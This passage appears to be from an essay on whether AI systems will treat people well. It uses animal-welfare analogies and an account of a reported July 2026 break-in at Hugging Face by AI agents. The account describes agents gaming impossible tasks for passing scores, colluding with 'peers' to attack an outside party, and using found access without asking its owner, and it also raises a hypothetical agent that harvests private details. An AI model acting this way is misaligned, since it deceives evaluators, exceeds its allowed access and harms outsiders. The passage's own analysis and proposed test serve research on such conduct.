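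McCluskey thinks the evidence for the two claims differs in quality. Researchers can measure the gains from cooperation fairly objectively, for example in income and life expectancy. But people use today's standards to judge whether the moral circle (the set of beings whose interests count) has grown in the right direction, so the trend would look good to them whether it reflected moral progress or just changing fashion. He also dislikes how adults have increasingly restricted children's freedom to wander during his lifetime, keeping them safe at the expense of their happiness. He can easily imagine AI treating us the same way.

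He suggests that our treatment of cats and chickens may be a better guide. It seems to him that greater human intelligence has not made people treat these animals more ethically, while greater wealth has helped slightly. Most people know about the ethical objections to factory farming but still seem to buy chicken mainly on price. By analogy, whether AIs look after us may depend on how much they would have to give up to do so. His view of how people treat animals fits the British study of vegetarians, in which the great majority of highly intelligent people still ate meat.

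The chickens also show that being depended on can bring little benefit. An egg farmer can't stay in business without hens, but he can replace any particular hen, and none of them can leave for a better farm. An AI industry that needed people to run its power stations might treat individual workers much the same way. Unlike the hens, people can leave, but only while they can switch to another system or do without one.

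People may also let AI agents choose which other agents get work. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) describes systems in which one AI agent divides up a task and recruits others, usually ranking them by ability, cost or past performance. Whether an agent was chosen would then depend on other agents. A translation agent that always delivered on time might get plenty of work even if it collected people's private details from the letters it translated. Hendrycks expects competition to favour this kind of exclusive cooperation. It isn't inevitable, since *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* cites research in which artificial agents placed in groups reduced favouritism and encouraged people to help outsiders.

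### The Hugging Face incident

In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, AI agents cooperated with one another against the interests of outsiders. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. Those that took part in the attack knew it was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

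Some of this help brought the helper no reward. Agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. Some arranged to send the group information after finishing their own tasks, when they could no longer use it themselves. By the definitions used here, this was prosocial behaviour towards other agents, and it looks more like a cooperative disposition than strategic cooperation. However, some of these agents had little to lose, because they had almost used up the resources for their own tasks when other agents recruited them, sometimes under considerable pressure.

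The agents also showed restraint. They developed ways to veto each other's plans and ask each other to wait. Before taking over a job from a teammate that had stopped responding, one agent announced a countdown so that others could object. The teammate thanked it when it returned. Another agent refused to join the attack because it judged the activity malicious. But most of the restraint served the group. One agent came across some access and decided it was free to use it because nobody on the message board had asked it to hold back. It apparently didn't ask whether the owner would object.

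The incident fits McCluskey's worry, but it is weak evidence that competition has already selected for this kind of loyalty. About 95 per cent of the agents were instances of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they responded to each other's requests. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training led to the behaviour.

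They also relied heavily on AI to read the records, including a model that had taken part. They warn that this could have made the agents' reasoning or teamwork look better than it was. The reports of generosity therefore need particular caution, although the attack is not in doubt.

If training to collaborate did produce the agents' loyalty, developers may be able to influence whom it covers. Researchers could train some groups of agents only with other agents and some with human teammates as well. They could then give every group a harmless test in which it would score higher by damaging the work of a human it had never met, who could not reward, restore or penalise it. If the groups with human teammates left that person's work alone more often, the loyalty they learned from working with people would have extended to someone they did not depend on.
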